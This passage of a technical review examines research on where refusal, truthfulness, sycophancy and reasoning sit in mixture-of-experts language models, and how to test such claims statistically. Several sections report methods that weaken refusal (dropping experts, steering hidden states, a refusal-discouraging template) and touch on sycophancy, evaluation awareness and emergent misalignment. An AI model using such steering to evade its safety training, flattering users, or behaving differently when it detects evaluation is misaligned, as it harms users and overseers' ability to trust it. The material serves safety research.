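Marbut and colleagues repeated the tests with two system prompts (text that a developer puts before every conversation) that tell the model to be safe. With these prompts, the average effect of the fixed expert directions fell from 76% of the whole-layer effect to 46%, according to the paper, though the results it lists for individual models average about 49%. The free directions fell less, from 88% to 74%, so the gap between free and fixed grew from about 12 points to 25, using the 49% figure.

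Marbut and colleagues suggest that models have two ways of refusing, one through the experts, which hold what the model learned about refusing in training, and one through attention, which brings in instructions from the system prompt. This fits what other researchers have found about attention and feed-forward networks in dense models. But Marbut and colleagues did not measure the attention steps, which they acknowledge a direct test would require.

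They also say that the gap reflects a refusal signal that bypasses the experts entirely. This doesn't follow, because the hidden state at a given layer includes what the experts of all earlier layers added. Suppose the refusal direction at layer 15 has a length of 10, of which that layer's experts contribute 2, the experts of earlier layers 5, and attention 3. An analysis of layer 15 alone would attribute 20% of the signal to experts, when their true share is 70%. The system prompt could widen the gap by making earlier layers contribute more, through either attention or experts.

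### Experts picked by routing frequency

Marbut and colleagues also asked whether the experts that run more often on harmful prompts are the ones whose directions affect refusal most. They compared these experts with others picked at random from the rest, after a first test had removed unpromising candidates from both groups.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the experts picked by routing frequency did better than random experts under all three system-prompt conditions. Without a system prompt, their average effect was 32%, compared with 12% for the random experts. In OLMoE and Mixtral they had no reliable advantage, and in Mixtral the random experts did better under both safety prompts. Across all experts, the rank correlation between an expert's difference in routing frequency and the effect of its direction ranged from −0.35 to 0.32, depending on the model and prompt.

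In GPT-OSS-20B, the expert whose direction was most similar to the whole layer's ranked between 56th and 288th of 768 by routing difference. In OLMoE, the corresponding expert ranked between 134th and 269th of 1,024. Someone looking for safety experts by counting how often they run would probably have missed both.

Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts they found by routing only detect harm. They draw on *SAFEx*, in which Lai and colleagues divide safety experts into those that detect harmful prompts and those that control the response. The experts with the most effective directions would then belong to the second group. Counting how often experts are used on answers, as Fayyaz and colleagues did, should be more likely to find that group. The division is plausible, but nobody has yet tested whether it explains the mismatch between routing and directions.

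Both comparisons with random experts that favour dedicated safety experts used OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. In the other two models that Marbut and colleagues studied, routing frequency did not indicate which experts produced the refusal. Dedicated safety experts may therefore be more a feature of how OpenAI trained these models than of mixture-of-experts models in general.

### Removing experts for speed

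If refusal depended on a few dedicated experts, removing other experts should leave it intact. A study of serving speed provides a test of this. Operators can make a mixture-of-experts model faster by running fewer experts per token than it was trained to use. They normally check that the model stays accurate, but Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, also checked refusal. For each token, they kept about two thirds of the experts the router picked and dropped the lowest-ranked ones, regardless of what those experts did.

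The table shows the change in the percentage of 472 harmful requests that each model answered, when the requests came inside a published template that discourages refusal. The third column shows whether the model rescales the weights of its chosen experts to a fixed total, as in the formula in the first section.

| Model | Experts kept per token | Weights rescaled | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
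| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | No | +18.4 points |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | No | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | No | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | Yes | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | Yes | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 8 | Yes | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | Yes | −5.3 |

Two other models that also don't rescale their weights answered significantly more harmful requests only after losing more experts. Two people who labelled responses without knowing which condition they came from confirmed the effect in Qwen1.5-MoE, though they put it at 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers. Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change when given the same requests without a template.

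General damage to the models doesn't explain the increase in harmful requests answered. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points in the three affected models. A compressed version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet the share of harmful requests it answered was 8.5 points lower.

The third column of the table suggests a different cause. When a model doesn't rescale its weights, dropping an expert also reduces the total weight of the experts' output. In the toy layer of the first section, experts 2 and 1 have weights of 0.609 and 0.224, or 0.833 together. Without rescaling, dropping expert 1 leaves 0.609, so the experts contribute less to the hidden state relative to everything else in it.

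Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues separated the effect of removing experts from the effect of reducing their total weight. Reducing the total weight while keeping all the experts made harmful answers more common in all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight did so only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, refusal therefore seems to depend on how much the experts contribute as a group. This is evidence that experts help to produce refusals, but not that particular experts specialise in doing so.

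Of the 101 responses that turned harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original response at the first token. Running fewer experts had moved the hidden state of the prompt's last token along the refusal direction, towards the harmless side. Moving it back removed 97% of the increase at the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while moving it along random directions had no such effect. The experts therefore affect refusal at least partly through the component of the hidden state that Arditi and colleagues identified.

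SafeStart, the proposed remedy, runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. It brought the change in harmful answers to between −0.6 and +1.3 points in the three models. On 889 new requests, harmful answers still increased by between 0.6 and 2.6 points. The protection can fail when a template dictates the answer's opening words, because the decision to comply may then come later.

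These results limit what we can infer from the random control in GPT-OSS-120B. That control altered experts that accounted for about 2% of the choices, while reducing OLMoE from eight experts to six removes 25%. GPT-OSS-20B kept refusing after losing a quarter of its active experts, so the GPT-OSS models may tolerate untargeted losses better than OLMoE.

### Recognising harm and writing the refusal

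Experts could affect one stage of a refusal and not another. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced refusal through the layers of Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages that uses six of 128 experts per layer, plus shared experts. They used 100 harmful requests, each with a matched harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The matching makes it less likely that their measurements reflect only the topic.

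They calculated one direction from the prompts, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another from the answers, which separates refusals from compliance. In the middle of the network, the first direction was nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The two directions were almost perpendicular to each other in every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The model therefore seems to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether it is refusing.

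The second direction was small in early layers and very large in the last one, partly because the hidden states in the last layer are unusually large in general.

Kompella and Mahajan then estimated how much each step contributes to the probability of a refusal by multiplying the step's output by its gradient, which shows how a small change in the output would affect the result. The experts of the last layer contributed most in favour of refusing (+9.5), and the attention step of the same layer contributed almost as much against it (−8.9). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts of the last layer also contributed towards refusal, and an earlier attention step contributed equally against it.

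In Sarvam-30B, much of the experts' contribution to the refusal came from the last layer's shared expert and a handful of ordinary experts a few layers earlier. Comparisons of routing, such as Fayyaz and colleagues', could not have revealed the shared expert's role.

The interventions, however, gave less support to the idea that experts produce the refusal. Tripling the output of the shared expert produced no refusals and ruined the model's text. Doubling the output of all the last layer's experts suppressed harmful answers to about half of only six test prompts, but it degraded the text and produced no clean refusals. Halving the opposing attention step worked much better. The model then refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only one of 35 harmless ones, with little loss of fluency. So the gradients suggest that experts produce refusals, but the most effective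 change to the last layer was to attention.

Strengthening the harm direction in the middle layers worked even better, provided the researchers repeated it for every token the model wrote. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had answered before and 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. The effect of a single application faded within about two layers. Refusal therefore seems to develop while the model writes, at least in this model, which reasons before it answers.

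The experts involved depend on the language. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts per layer whose use correlated most with harm. In the middle of the network, English and each Indian language had five to seven of these experts in common. In the last layer they had at most two in common, and the average overlap was no higher than chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same pattern. Vocabulary may account for some of the low overlap in the last layer, since routing in late layers tends to follow the next token and a refusal in Tamil doesn't use English words.

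This appears to conflict with the transfer of steering from English to Italian and Thai, which Fayyaz and colleagues take as a sign that the same experts are involved in refusal in several languages. But their experts were mostly in the middle layers, where Kompella and Mahajan also found considerable overlap. We would expect both results if middle-layer experts respond to harm in any language and late-layer experts help produce the refusal in a particular language.

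### Three accounts of where refusal sits

The evidence bears on three possible explanations for refusal. It could depend on dedicated experts that the router picks when a request is harmful. It could arise inside experts that the router picks for the topic, but whose output differs when the request is harmful. Or it could come mostly from other parts of the model, mainly attention.

The first two accounts differ in how an expert comes to contribute to the refusal direction. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the shares of harmful and harmless prompts on which an expert runs. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be its average weighted output along the refusal direction when it does run. Its contribution is then

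$$f_1 m_1 - f_0 m_0 = (f_1 - f_0)\,\frac{m_1 + m_0}{2} + \frac{f_1 + f_0}{2}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

The first term comes from a change in routing and the second from a change in what the expert returns.

| Expert | Runs on harmless prompts | Runs on harmful prompts | Output, harmless | Output, harmful | From routing | From output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

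A is the kind of expert that the first account describes, and B is the kind that the second describes. They contribute equally to the refusal direction, but counting how often experts run would identify only A.

The best evidence for experts like A comes from GPT-OSS. In GPT-OSS-120B, suppressing the chosen experts had a far larger effect on refusal than suppressing random ones, though there are doubts about that control. In GPT-OSS-20B, routing frequency helped identify the relevant experts. The evidence from other models is weak. Routing frequency did not help in OLMoE or Mixtral, and in three models refusal weakened when researchers removed experts without considering what those experts did.

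*RARE* provides the clearest evidence that a model can switch between refusing and complying while using largely the same experts. The method that had raised TruthfulQA scores changes hidden states while largely preserving routing, and Zhang and colleagues also applied it to refusal. Refusals fell in all six models they tested, and the average share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 37 when they steered the choice of experts directly with SteerMoE.

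That result counts against the view that refusal always needs its own route, but it doesn't distinguish the second account from the third, because the effect could again come from either the experts or attention. MMLU accuracy also fell by ten points on average, so the change affected more than refusal.

SafeStart and the study of Sarvam-30B better support the second account. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, lowering the weight of the experts' output was enough to weaken refusal, even with the same number of experts running on each token. In Sarvam-30B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the last layer's experts contribute most towards refusing, according to the gradients. Marbut and colleagues' results for random experts also fit this account, since many of those experts carried a usable refusal signal although the router did not favour them on harmful prompts. Nobody has yet measured the formula's two terms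 for refusal, so we can't say how much of the experts' contribution comes from what they return and how much from small changes in which experts run.

The main evidence for the third account is the gap between whole-layer and expert directions, but experts in earlier layers could explain that gap. Attention clearly matters, because only attention can carry information from a system prompt or the wording of a request to the token where the answer begins. In Sarvam-30B, though, the attention step with the largest effect on the final layer's output worked against refusal. If that holds in other models, attention may determine whether a model refuses without producing the refusal itself.

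## Truthfulness, honesty and reasoning effort

A reader can usually tell from an answer whether a model has refused, but not whether it has answered honestly, because honesty depends on what the model represents as true. Most studies of truthfulness in experts do not measure this.

An answer is true if it matches the facts, honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true, and grounded if it matches a supplied document. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a user gives it a document that names Melbourne. If the user asks for the capital, "Canberra" would be the true answer, "Sydney" the honest one, and "Melbourne" the grounded one.

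| Answer | True | Honest | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | no | no |
| Sydney | no | yes | no |
| Melbourne | no | no | yes |

The answer "Melbourne, according to the document" could be both grounded and honest. The context faithfulness experiments measured whether answers were grounded in the context, while TruthfulQA, which Zhang and colleagues used, measures whether answers are true.

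### Detecting hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) trained a detector, InnerExpert, to predict which tokens of an answer are part of a hallucination. They tested it on OLMoE and on Gemma-4-26B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer and one shared expert.

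InnerExpert uses data from the router to measure how evenly the probabilities are spread, how much each expert has contributed to the answer so far, and how concentrated expert use is. It then measures how varied the experts' outputs are and how similar the chosen experts' outputs are to one another. The idea is that experts' outputs may differ more when the model lacks knowledge. InnerExpert also uses scores from ordinary hidden states and attention.

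The training questions came from a news quiz covering 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every question twice, once with reference evidence in the prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared the answers with the evidence and marked unsupported passages. On a sample of 200 answers, its labels agreed with a human annotator's 86.5% of the time. The labels conflate whether an answer is true with whether the evidence supports it, and they do not measure honesty, which depends on what the model represents as true.

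The table gives average scores on five test sets: news questions from the first half of 2026, SQuAD, TruthfulQA and two other collections of factual questions. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. HaluNet and LLM-Check are existing detectors that do not use routing.

| Detector | Information used | OLMoE | Gemma |
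|---|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert, best version | Router, experts, hidden states, attention | 0.882 | 0.912 |
| HaluNet | Token probabilities, hidden states | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| LLM-Check, hidden-state score | Hidden states | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Evenness of expert use | Router | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Evenness of router probabilities | Router | 0.565 | 0.327 |

These results don't establish that routing adds information beyond what ordinary hidden states contain. Fonseca and colleagues did not test this directly by training a version of InnerExpert without the router and expert signals. InnerExpert's lead over HaluNet is small, and four of the five classifiers they tried scored below HaluNet on Gemma. OLMoE's scores also depend on few supported answers, only 19 out of 400 on TruthfulQA.

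InnerExpert's lead on Gemma is much larger for individual tokens, where it scores 0.753 against 0.551 for the best alternative. But the token-level alternatives are single scores with no trained classifier, so training alone could account for the difference.

### What the detector may be responding to

The presence of evidence in the prompt predicts the labels well. In the training data, GLM-5.1 marked 85.4% of Gemma's answers as hallucinated when the prompt contained no evidence, but only 13.3% when it did. A detector that flagged every answer to a prompt without evidence, and no others, would catch 86.5% of Gemma's hallucinated answers and correctly pass 85.6% of the supported ones, for a score of 0.86, the average of the two. The same calculation gives 0.80 for OLMoE.

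InnerExpert could detect this difference from routing, since Fayyaz and colleagues found that a document in the prompt changes which experts run. The problem may affect all the test sets. According to the InnerExpert paper's text, the models answered three of them only without evidence, but its table of answer counts lists equal numbers with and without evidence.

Answer length is another possible clue. In the examples that Fonseca and colleagues publish, Gemma often answers in a few words when it has evidence ("Luke Humphries") and in full sentences when it doesn't. Several of InnerExpert's signals accumulate over the answer, including the effective number of experts in a layer:

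$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

Here $u_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the routing weight so far. In the toy layer of the first section, the first token uses two experts with weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.65. If the next token uses the other two experts with the same weights, $N_{\text{eff}}$ doubles to 3.3. Longer answers therefore tend to use more experts, whether or not they are true. This may be why evenness of expert use scored 0.884 by itself on Gemma but only 0.613 on OLMoE, whose answers are usually full sentences whether true or not. Hidden-state scores accumulate too, so length could also help the ordinary detectors.

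Even without these problems, successful detection would support only the claim that routing predicts hallucinations, the weakest of the four claims about encoding, because Fonseca and colleagues didn't change any experts. Their classifier also combines more than a thousand inputs from all layers, so it does not identify particular experts that produce hallucinations. Because most of the text can be recovered from routing, the classifier could be learning to recognise the kinds of statement that models often get wrong, such as exact dates.

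### "Cognitive experts"

Reasoning models write out their working between opening and closing markers before they answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, used these markers to look for "cognitive experts", a "hypothetical construct" they use for experts that direct reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, and Qwen3-235B, which runs 8 of 128. Their tests measure whether answers are correct, not whether they are honest or grounded.

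They scored the association between a token $x$ and an expert $i$ by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{nPMI}(x, i) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{p(i \mid x)}{p(i)}}{-\log_2 p(x, i)}$$

Here $p(i \mid x)$ is the share of occurrences of token $x$ on which the expert runs, $p(i)$ is the share of all tokens on which it runs, and $p(x, i)$ is the share of all tokens that are $x$ and on which the expert runs. The score is 1 if the expert runs on every occurrence of $x$ and nowhere else, and 0 if the expert and the token are unrelated. Suppose a model writes 30 answers of 9,219 tokens each, with one opening marker per answer. An expert that runs on every opening marker, and on one in 32 tokens overall, scores 5/13.2 = 0.38.

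Wang, Chen and colleagues subtracted each expert's scores for the closing marker and the word "Alternatively" from its score for the opening marker. They then multiplied the weights of the two highest-scoring experts by 64 whenever the router picked them.

The selection rule uses $p(i \mid x)$, the measure of vocabulary specialisation that Muennighoff and colleagues defined, and applies it to the opening marker. A high score could mean that an expert responds to that marker, or to the start of an answer, where the marker always appears. Subtracting the score for the closing marker removes experts that respond to both markers, but not those that respond only to the opening marker.

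In DeepSeek-R1, the same two experts ranked highest for mathematics and physics. Wang, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of a general reasoning function, but the marker is also the same in both subjects, so the experts may be responding to that instead. Neither expert was in the top five for biology, which doesn't fit either explanation well.

Steering could still show that the chosen experts influence reasoning, regardless of what the selection rule picked out. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems answered correctly before and after steering. AIME is a mathematics competition, and each test set has 30 problems.

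| Model and year | One answer per problem | Average of 16 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 2024 | 73.3 → 83.3 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 63.3 → 73.3 | 68.5 → 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, 2024 | 86.7 → 86.7 | 84.0 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, 2025 | 66.7 → 73.3 | 82.7 → 82.1 |

Each ten-point gain means three more problems solved. The researchers chose the number of experts and the multiplier using the 2024 problems, so DeepSeek-R1's gain on that test is probably too high. The 2025 problems were new, but the gain there disappears when the model answers each problem 16 times.

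Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that random sampling dilutes the effect of steering, since the single answers came from always choosing the most probable token. A simpler explanation is that one answer to each of 30 problems is an unreliable measure. The unmodified Qwen3-235B scored 16 points lower on the 2025 problems with one answer per problem than with 16, a difference more than twice the model's reported gain from steering.

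The benefit is doubtful in science, even with single answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, boosting the two experts lowered DeepSeek-R1's physics score from 91.9% to 89.5%, raised its chemistry score from 49.5% to 50.4% and left biology unchanged at 79.0%. Boosting experts chosen using the chemistry questions raised physics to 95.4% and chemistry to 52.7%, but lowered biology to 68.4%.

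The team compared the chosen experts with two random ones, which scored 66.7% on the 2024 problems at the same multiplier. But they tested only one random pair, and at other multipliers that pair scored as high as 76.7% and the chosen pair as low as 46.7%.

Multiplying a weight by 64 is also a drastic change. In the toy layer, it would raise expert 1's weight from 0.269 to 17.2 and change the layer's output from (0.538, 0.731, 0.462) to about (34.4, 0.7, −16.5). When the researchers rescaled the weights to sum to one again, DeepSeek-R1's score on the 2025 problems stayed at 63.3%. The reported gain on those problems therefore depended on making the experts' output larger as well as on favouring two of them.

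With one answer per problem, steering shortened DeepSeek-R1's answers by about 10% on the 2024 problems and lengthened them by about 7% on the 2025 ones, so "reasoning effort" here does not mean longer reasoning.

The paper's list of mathematics experts for Qwen3-235B repeats the DeepSeek-R1 list, including an expert numbered 182, though Qwen3-235B has only 128 experts per layer. The two experts that the team boosted in Qwen3-235B are not on the list, so we can't check how they ranked.

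Even a real improvement from rerouting would not show that some experts direct reasoning. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compares a model's usual choice of experts with other sets of the same size. On tokens that the model found hard to predict, some of the other sets consistently gave the correct token a higher probability. Retraining only the last layer's router changed results on competition mathematics in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Ordinary routing therefore leaves room for improvement, and rerouting could raise scores simply by happening to choose better sets of experts.

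### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means changing an answer to suit the user's stated opinion. It is closer to dishonesty than a wrong answer is, because researchers can compare the answer with the one the model gives when the user states no opinion. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and a Granite model, using 8,234 multiple-choice items, each in one version with an opinion and one without.

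Let $s$ be the model's score for the option that agrees with the user minus its score for the other option. The belief push is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{opinion}} - s_{\text{neutral}}$$

If $s$ is 0.4 without the opinion and 1.6 with it, the push is 1.2. A model that would have agreed anyway has a push near zero, so the measure doesn't count coincidental agreement as sycophancy. A large push doesn't show dishonesty, because the user may have persuaded the model, which would then be agreeing honestly.

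To find where the push arises, the researchers swapped the outputs of individual components between the two versions of an item. This tests whether a component causes the push, not just whether it predicts it. They looked for components whose neutral output reduced the push when inserted into the opinion version, and whose opinion output created it when inserted into the neutral version. They found five such experts in OLMoE and six in Granite, but none in Qwen1.5-MoE. They attribute Qwen's lack of them to its shared experts, whose routing cannot differ. Each model also had between eight and thirteen such attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step).

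They then compared several ways to reduce the push. The table shows what percentage of the push each one removed and, in brackets, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a percentage of its original level.

| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the router | 39 (68) | 23 (83) | 41 (85) |
| Subtract a fixed amount from component outputs | 42 (72) | 31 (65) | 38 (75) |
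| Subtract in proportion to the opinion signal | 77 (100) | 87 (92) | 60 (103) |
| Learned, token-dependent edit | 90 (115) | 63 (111) | 32 (115) |

Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what components compute than on which experts run. But subtracting a fixed amount also changes what components compute, and it did little better than reweighting the router. So the advantage of the last two methods seems to come from adapting the edit to each case. The edited components also included attention, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from experts.

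The router method was at a disadvantage too. *THESIS-MoE* took it from *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (2026), which developed it for stereotypes, not sycophancy. It also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which the other edits did not affect. It therefore seems to have altered every token, while the others altered only the token at which the model chose its answer. The better methods had a drawback as well, lowering MMLU accuracy to between 80% and 89% of its original level.

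The paired prompts have the same weakness as those in SteerMoE's faithfulness experiment. They differ in whether the user states an opinion, not in whether the model adopts it. An expert that only detects the user's opinion could therefore pass the swapping test if later layers use that information to produce agreement. Comparing items where the model changed its answer to match the opinion with similar items where it kept its answer would help to distinguish experts that detect an opinion from those that make the model adopt it.

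### Deception, evaluation awareness and personas

We know of no controlled test of whether a model's routing changes when it answers dishonestly, recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), or adopts a persona.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a marker when it recognises an evaluation but seldom says so in words. Researchers could adapt this work to compare routing on similar prompts that did and didn't produce the marker. They would have to record routing before the marker appears, or they might find experts that respond to the marker itself, as may have happened with the "cognitive experts".

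Persona research has so far focused on features of the hidden state. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study it in four open-weight models. The narrow training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and changing individual features could make a model more or less misaligned. A stronger persona feature could change which experts run, but that would only show that routing reflects the persona.

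To test honesty, researchers would first need questions that a model answers consistently under neutral conditions, as evidence of what it represents as true. They would then need a situation in which it sometimes gives the opposite answer, for example because its role gives it a reason to mislead. Comparing routing between honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt would keep the topic and instructions fixed. If researchers instead told the model to lie in half of the prompts, any difference in routing could come from the instruction rather than the dishonesty.

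Each fact should also appear in two questions with opposite answers. For a model that represents Canberra as the capital of Australia, the pairs would be as follows.

| Question | Honest answer | Dishonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Yes | No |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | Yes |

An expert that responds only to the word "no" would run more often in the dishonest answer to the first question and the honest answer to the second, so its average risk difference would be zero. An expert linked to dishonesty would run more often in both dishonest answers, but so would an expert linked to falsehood. Researchers would need questions that the model consistently gets wrong to tell these two apart. If the model represents Sydney as Australia's capital, its honest answers are false and its dishonest ones are true, so the expert linked to falsehood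 would run more often when the model is honest.

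## How to test a claim about a behavioural expert

Suppose a team reports that an expert specialises in context faithfulness because it runs more often when the model follows a supplied document than when the model answers from memory. Topic, vocabulary, chance or general damage to the model could also explain the evidence. The router might also respond to the behaviour while the expert contributes nothing to it. The tests below address these explanations, starting with the tests that take the least work, because intervening on an expert is of little use if its link to the behaviour disappears when the topic is held fixed.

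### Crossing topic with behaviour

A model may follow documents more readily on subjects it knows little about. Suppose that 80% of the faithful answers a team collects are about wars and 20% are about chemistry, and that the proportions are reversed for the unfaithful answers. Suppose also that one expert runs on 40% of tokens about wars and 5% of tokens about chemistry, whether or not the model follows the document.

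| Texts | Faithful answers | Unfaithful answers | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Chemistry | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Both together | 33% | 12% | +21 points |

The combined rates are 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 and 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12. The 21-point difference is about as large as any that Fayyaz and colleagues found for faithfulness in GPT-OSS-20B, even though this expert responds only to the topic.

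To avoid the error, the team can collect equal numbers of answers for each combination of topic and behaviour, or compute the risk difference within each topic and average the results. It should also report each topic separately, because differences of +10 and −10 points in two topics would average to zero. If the difference has the same sign in many unrelated topics, topic is no longer a good explanation.

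Two documents on the same topic still differ in wording, so the team also needs paraphrases. It could write each document in eight ways, keep the question identical, and sort the eight prompts by whether the model followed the document. It would then compare how often each expert runs on the question's tokens. Pairs of wordings that led to the same behaviour give a baseline for how much wording alone changes the routing. If an expert's rate differs by 6 points on average between two wordings that both produced faithful answers, a difference of 7 points between a faithful and an unfaithful one is little evidence that the expert is linked to faithfulness. Sampling several answers to one unchanged prompt would not provide this baseline, because the routing while the model reads the prompt would be the same each time. The three routing probes that Zhang and colleagues ran on refusal lack such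 a baseline.

A comparison of prompts with and without a document, like SteerMoE's, should also include prompts with an irrelevant document of the same length. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) padded the prompts of a dense model, Gemma 2 2B, to match the length of prompts tuned for sorting online comments. The padding substantially changed the model's hidden states and made its answers worse. Extra text can therefore change the hidden states a router receives without improving the model's answers.

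### Predicting the behaviour beyond topic and token

Crossing works for a few topics, but it becomes unwieldy if the team also wants to hold every token fixed. Conditional mutual information expresses the same idea as a single number. It measures how much knowing the routing reduces our uncertainty about the behaviour when we already know the topic and token:

$$I(R;B \mid T) = \sum_t p(t) \sum_{r,b} p(r,b \mid t)\, \log_2 \frac{p(r,b \mid t)}{p(r \mid t)\, p(b \mid t)}$$

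Here $R$ is whether the expert runs, $B$ is whether the answer is faithful, and $T$ is the topic and token. The result is zero if routing and behaviour are unrelated within every value of $T$, and at most one bit for a behaviour with two outcomes. Leaving out $T$ gives the ordinary mutual information.

As a small example, let $T$ be only the topic. Expert A is the one from the table above. Expert B runs on 30% of tokens in faithful answers and 10% in unfaithful ones, in both topics.

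| Expert | Overall risk difference | Mutual information | Conditional on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 points | 0.047 bits | 0 |
| B | 20 points | 0.047 bits | 0.030 bits |

The two experts look the same until we condition on the topic. To see where B's figure comes from, take 100 tokens from answers about wars, 80 of them faithful. B runs on 24 of the 80 and on 2 of the other 20. If routing and behaviour were unrelated, we would expect 20.8 and 5.2. The sum for wars is therefore

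$$0.24 \log_2 \tfrac{24}{20.8} + 0.02 \log_2 \tfrac{2}{5.2} + 0.56 \log_2 \tfrac{56}{59.2} + 0.18 \log_2 \tfrac{18}{14.8} = 0.028$$

The same calculation for chemistry gives 0.033, and the average is 0.030. B loses some information because the topic already predicts part of the behaviour.

Conditioning on tokens as well leaves much less data. Zhou and colleagues kept only the kinds of token that occurred in all 18 of their groups of text, which left between 6 and 11 kinds, covering 9% to 16% of the positions. This was still enough to show that the neurons used for the same tokens differed between domains, so vocabulary did not fully explain the differences.

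Small samples also inflate the estimate. Even if routing and behaviour are unrelated, $n$ independent tokens will give about $1/(2n \ln 2)$ bits on average. With 24 occurrences of each token in each topic, that is 0.030 bits, as much as B's real effect. The team can estimate this excess by repeatedly shuffling the behaviour labels among prompts on the same topic, recomputing the information each time, and averaging the results. They can then subtract that average from the original estimate.

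Controlling for topic and token may not be enough, because routing can also identify the individual question. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compared which experts ran when a model was about to produce one particular token. At the token that ends a Qwen model's answer, the routing still distinguished ten mathematics problems almost perfectly. If a model follows the document on some questions and not on others, a classifier trained on routing could appear to detect faithfulness by learning which questions those are.

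Researchers could train one classifier on topic and tokens and another that also receives the routing, then compare their predictions on questions left out of training. If the second is clearly better, topic, tokens and memorised questions don't explain the difference. This would still be evidence only that routing helps predict the behaviour, not that the experts cause it.

### Counting chance findings

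GPT-OSS-120B has 4,608 experts. A team that tested each one for a link to faithfulness at the 5% significance level would expect about 230 to pass by chance (4,608 × 0.05), even if none had a real link. If 500 experts passed, almost half could be chance findings.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, here 4,608. Each expert must then pass at about 0.00001, which makes even one false finding unlikely but misses many weak effects. Holm's version is slightly more lenient. It applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, uses 0.05/4,607 for the next, and continues in this way until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is at most its rank times 0.05/4,608. All experts up to that rank pass. If 300 pass,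 we should expect no more than about 15 to be false.

An expert can pass such a test even when the effect is small. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied a small research model with 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers. With false findings limited to 5%, between 30% and 40% of the experts in each layer received grammatical words such as "were" and "or" unusually often. When they also required a strong preference (an odds ratio above 10), 77 of the 1,024 experts in the first layer remained. A team should report each expert's risk difference as well as whether the expert passed.

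These corrections assume that each p-value is right, and it will not be if the team counts tokens as independent. Suppose each behaviour has 50 prompts with 200 tokens each, and an expert runs on about an eighth of the tokens. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two tokens of the same text in whether the expert runs. The effective number of tokens is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

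where $n$ is the total and $m$ the number per prompt. With a correlation of only 0.05, 10,000 tokens are worth about 913. A risk difference of 2 points would be 4.3 standard errors from zero if the tokens were independent, but it is really only 1.3.

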